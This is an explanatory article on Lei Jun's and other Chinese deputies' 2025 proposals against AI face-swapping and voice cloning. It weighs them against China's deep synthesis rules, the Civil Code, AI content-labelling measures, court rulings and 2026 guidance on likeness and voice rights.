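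## What did Lei Jun and other deputies ask for on face-swapping and voice cloning?

In October 2024, videos appeared online that used AI to imitate the voice of Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and an NPC deputy. Lei responded that this wasn't a good use of AI (Cao, 2025, *Guardrails needed for AI growth*). On 4 March 2025, at the start of the annual session, Lei asked for a law against such fakes. "I am one of the primary victims myself," Lei told an interviewer that day (TMTPost, 2025, *Xiaomi CEO Calls for Legislation to Tackle AI Face-Swapping...*).

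Lei wanted a single-issue law (danxingfa, 单行法), which would be much narrower than the AI law in the motions. Xiaomi's official account published the text with four other proposals from Lei, and Laoyaoba (2025), a Chinese technology news site, reprinted all five. The other four were all close to Xiaomi's business and covered self-driving cars, the wider market around electric cars, AI devices and the design of electric cars' number plates.

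### What Lei proposed

Lei acknowledged that face-swapping and voice cloning have become popular in film, advertising and social media. But he said that pictures and recordings of a person are easy to get, the tools take little skill, and the people who misuse them are hard to trace. The harms he listed were violations of portrait rights and personal information, fraud, and damage to reputations on a scale that is hard to repair.

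Lei named three sets of existing or planned rules: the provisions on "deep synthesis" (the regulators' term for AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video), the interim measures on generative AI, and a draft on labelling AI-generated content. He called them useful exploration but thought their legal rank was too low, their content was general and scattered, and the agencies' responsibilities overlapped or were unclear. Victims therefore have to rely on separate articles about privacy, likeness and reputation in China's basic laws.

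Lei proposed to "explore" a single-issue law on a representative problem such as face-swapping and voice cloning. The law would set clear red lines for their use, improve the rules of evidence in infringement cases, punish crimes committed with AI more heavily, and sort cases by type and seriousness. But the text doesn't specify which uses to ban, what a victim should have to prove, or how much heavier the penalties should be, so a ministry that received it would have had to decide these itself.

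Lei's second group of requests concerned companies. He described software providers, content makers, users who share content, online platforms, banks and telecoms operators as links in one chain, and wanted them to prevent fakes, interrupt their spread and punish those responsible. Platforms and messaging services would put more staff and money into checking content, handling complaints and responding to emergencies. The heading of this part calls for holding platforms to their duties, but the requests are mild. Lei asked the state to "support" companies that develop detection tools, and to "encourage" industry pacts, awards for well-run platforms and cooperation across borders. The text proposes no fines or deadlines for platforms.

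Finally, Lei asked for public education. He thought scams mainly targeted young people, because they are curious about new technology, and older people, because many lack digital skills. He proposed that schools add ethics to their AI textbooks, that older people get separate sessions, and that short-video platforms, where many of the fakes appear, carry tips on spotting flaws in them. He also wanted people to guard their faces, voices and fingerprints more carefully, though this would do less for people as famous as Lei, who already have hours of recordings online.

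### Was it a motion?

Lei's proposal on face-swapping was a suggestion (jianyi, 建议). That word is in the title of all five texts, and the one on face-swapping mentions no co-sponsors. But the English-language Global Times' *NPC deputies, CPPCC members call for stronger governance on AI deepfakes* (2025) called Lei's proposal a "motion", and used the same word for one by Li Dongsheng, the founder of the electronics company TCL. A Chinese headline in the OECD's press round-up, *Lei Jun Urges Strict Regulations on AI Face-Swapping and Voice Synthesis* (2025), called Lei's text a ti'an (提案), the term for proposals by members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the political advisory body that meets at the same time as the NPC.

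It's unclear whether any deputy filed a formal motion on deepfakes in 2024 or 2025. The reports of "motions" by Lei and Li mention neither 30 sponsors nor a delegation, so they are weak evidence that either deputy filed one. The lists of motions in the Standing Committee's gazette would be much better evidence.

No agency appears to have published a reply to Lei either, though he should have received one within six months at most. A local example suggests what such a reply can look like. Liu Chen, a deputy to Shanghai's own people's congress, made a suggestion about malicious uses of AI that harm businesses. The city's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) marked the suggestion "adopted and resolved" in its published answer, *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026). The answer opens with work already done, including a joint policy against people who fake evidence to claim compensation, monitoring of AI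 misuse online, and the national labelling rules, so even a favourable reply can mostly describe existing policy.

### Other proposals in March 2025

Nearly ten deputies and CPPCC members had made suggestions about AI fakery by 4 March, according to Fu, a reporter for a Chinese financial news service. Only the deputies could have submitted motions, which are more formal than suggestions. CPPCC members can give advice, but they can't submit motions to the NPC or vote on laws.

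| Person | Role in 2025 | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Lei Jun, Xiaomi | NPC deputy | A single-issue law, better platform controls and public education |
| Li Dongsheng, TCL | NPC deputy | Compulsory labels and penalties for misuse |
| Zhong Zheng, Midea | NPC deputy | Amendments to existing laws, including the Copyright Law |
| Jin Dong, actor | CPPCC member | Better rules on face-swapping |
| Enzat Tohti, from Xinjiang | CPPCC member | Quick legislation, stronger regulation and more accountability for platforms |

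Li's proposal was the most concrete. According to the website of Science and Technology Daily (2025), Li wanted companies that provide deep synthesis services to label everything they generate, and platforms to make users label generated videos and audio when they post them. Regulators were already preparing labeling rules and had consulted the public on them.

Zhong, a vice-president of the appliance maker Midea, was worried about fake videos of celebrities and experts that cheat consumers, especially older ones. Cao reports that Zhong wanted to amend laws such as the Copyright Law to make clear who is liable when AI-generated content infringes someone's rights. This could be faster than writing a new law, but the Copyright Law is poorly suited to regulating deepfakes because it protects works such as films, and a person's face or natural voice isn't a work. An amendment to it might do more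 for the owner of the original footage than for the person in it.

Like Lei, the actor Jin spoke as a victim, since swindlers had impersonated him to get money. Enzat Tohti was more concerned with false news. The Global Times report cites AI-generated pictures of a "buried boy" that circulated after an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025. A law limited to faces and voices might not have covered those pictures, because they needn't copy any real person. Single-issue laws all have this weakness, because lawmakers have to decide where the issue ends.

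Some thought the most urgent problems did not require a new statute. Zhang Yi, a lawyer and CPPCC member, suggested interpreting current laws or having regulators issue guidance, with local rules and pilot schemes for particular uses. Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission had set out a similar sequence in 2024.

### Were the existing rules as weak as Lei said?

Lei was right about the rank of the existing rules, which are ministry-level. Three agencies issued the deep synthesis provisions in November 2022, and these took effect on 10 January 2023. The generative AI measures took effect in August 2023. Lei's word "scattered" is also fair, since *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the law firm Han Kun (2026), lists separate rules for different uses of AI.

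Calling the deep synthesis provisions "general" is only partly fair. They include a very broad ban on using the technology to infringe other people's rights, but they also address face-swapping and voice cloning directly. A company that offers tools for editing faces or voices must prompt its users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. It must also put a conspicuous label on swapped faces and imitated voices that could mislead the public. The consent rule is weak because a user who wants to make a deepfake of Lei Jun can ignore the prompt, and the provisions don't require the company to check with Lei.

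The internet regulator is the lead agency. Under Article 3 it coordinates, while the telecoms and police authorities supervise within their own fields. These roles can overlap, so a victim may still not know where to complain.

Lei seems to underrate the Civil Code in his proposal. The full NPC passed the Code in 2020, so low legal rank is not a problem here. Diao (2025) sets out the main articles in *Analysis of Legal Issues Related to Personalized Synthetic Content*. Article 1018 gives people the right to decide who makes, uses and publishes their likeness, and Article 1023 extends similar protection to the voice. Article 1019 forbids using information technology to forge someone's likeness. Diao, a vice-president in Tencent's legal department, adds that the generative AI measures require consent, or another legal basis, for personal information in training data. A developer should therefore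 explain the purpose and get a singer's explicit consent before using recordings to train a voice model.

A court had already applied these rules to a cloned voice. A voice-over artist found audiobooks online in what sounded like her voice, and sued five companies in the Beijing Internet Court. According to Cao, a media company had passed recordings of her to a software developer without permission, and the developer had used them to build an AI voice. The court found that the AI voice copied her vocal characteristics, intonation and pronunciation closely enough to be identifiable as hers. In April 2024 it ruled that the media company and the developer had infringed her voice rights. It was the first such case in China, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026).

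The voice-over artist had advantages that Lei lacked, because the defendants were companies and the court could trace the recordings from one to the next. The fake Lei videos were clips on social media, where it is much harder to establish who made the original and who copied it. Chinese law therefore seems to protect a person's face and voice fairly well, and the larger gap is in enforcement. Lei's requests on evidence and on platforms' complaint systems address that gap better than the request for a higher-ranking law does.

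Heavier criminal penalties require a statute, but China normally changes them by amending the Criminal Law, and using a cloned voice to defraud someone is already a crime. A separate law on face-swapping might therefore add little on criminal penalties.

Diao thinks platforms can deal with much of the problem by removing content once a rights holder complains. When a fake copies a specific singer's voice, it's usually clear whether the singer agreed, so the legal question isn't difficult. This is reasonable, but Tencent runs large platforms and has an interest in waiting for complaints. Someone with a thousand impersonators would also have to find them before complaining. In 2025 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, banned more than 1,000 accounts that used AI to impersonate the businessman Yu Donglai in unauthorised marketing, according to OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake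 Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025). Regulators in the city of Quanzhou fined one company 150,000 yuan (about $21,000) and confiscated its illegal gains.

Around the same time, Beijing's market regulator handled its first case of an advertiser using AI to forge images of well-known people, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). Officials could punish these advertisers under existing law, but the contrast between one fine and more than 1,000 banned accounts suggests that most impersonators lose only their accounts.

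### Labels on AI-generated content

The labelling rules are the clearest change after Lei's proposal, but the proposal didn't prompt them. Lei noted in the proposal that public consultation on the draft rules had already ended. Regulators published the final measures on 14 March 2025, before officials had assigned that year's suggestions to agencies. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard.

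They require two kinds of label. A visible label is one people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a video or a spoken notice in a recording. A hidden label is information in the file's metadata, including a marker that the content is AI-generated and a name or code for the company that provided the service. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

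Platforms check what arrives. Suppose someone makes a video with a cloned voice and uploads it:

- If the platform finds a hidden label, it must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated.
- If there is no hidden label but the user declares the video, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the video as suspected AI-generated content.

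This gives Li, the TCL founder, most of what he wanted. It does less for Lei, because viewers can learn from a label that a voice is fake, but the person whose voice was cloned gets no control over its use. A fraudster can also use a tool that adds no hidden label and post the result without declaring it, in which case the fake will be labeled only if the platform detects it.

### Rules on likeness and voice in 2026

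On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court came closer to what Lei had asked for by issuing its first guidance on AI disputes, in 24 articles. Global Times' *China’s top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026) cites People's Daily as saying that the court acted because new legal problems were emerging and China still has no dedicated AI law.

According to the state broadcaster's summary, anyone who uses AI to make a recognisable digital figure of a person without consent, and then uses or publishes it, infringes that person's rights. The same goes for training AI on someone's voice without consent to produce a recognisable imitation. Using the figure or voice to spread falsehoods that damage the person's reputation is a separate infringement. Close relatives can sue over digital versions of the dead. Consumers can claim punitive damages from sellers who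 defraud them with fake celebrity endorsements, so a seller may have to pay both the celebrity and the customers.

The guidance also lets people ask for an injunction before a judgment if delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. Xinhua gives the example of someone whose altered face appears in false sexual claims. An AI company can be liable if it learns that its system has produced infringing content and fails to act in time. A user who deliberately prompts a system to produce such content can also be liable.

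These limits are much clearer than those in Lei's proposal. The court also set out to improve how judges establish facts and examine evidence in AI cases. But it is applying existing laws and can't raise criminal penalties, and it left open some questions on which there is no consensus yet.

Meanwhile, the internet regulator published draft rules in April 2026 on "digital virtual humans", such as AI presenters and customer-service avatars. The consultation closed on 6 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026). Companies would need a person's separate consent to use their likeness or voice, and would have to delete the data if the person withdrew consent. Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes* reports that the draft would also ban using digital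 humans to get past face or voice recognition, which would address a common worry that criminals could use deepfakes to get into other people's accounts.

Chen (2026), a law professor at Nankai University, praises the draft in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* for dividing responsibility among technology suppliers, service providers, users, and those who spread the results. Either the provider or the user would bear final responsibility, depending on who actually controls the digital human. Chen was still urging regulators in August to bring the rules into force, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Separate rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, but they mainly cover emotional dependence on AI companions.
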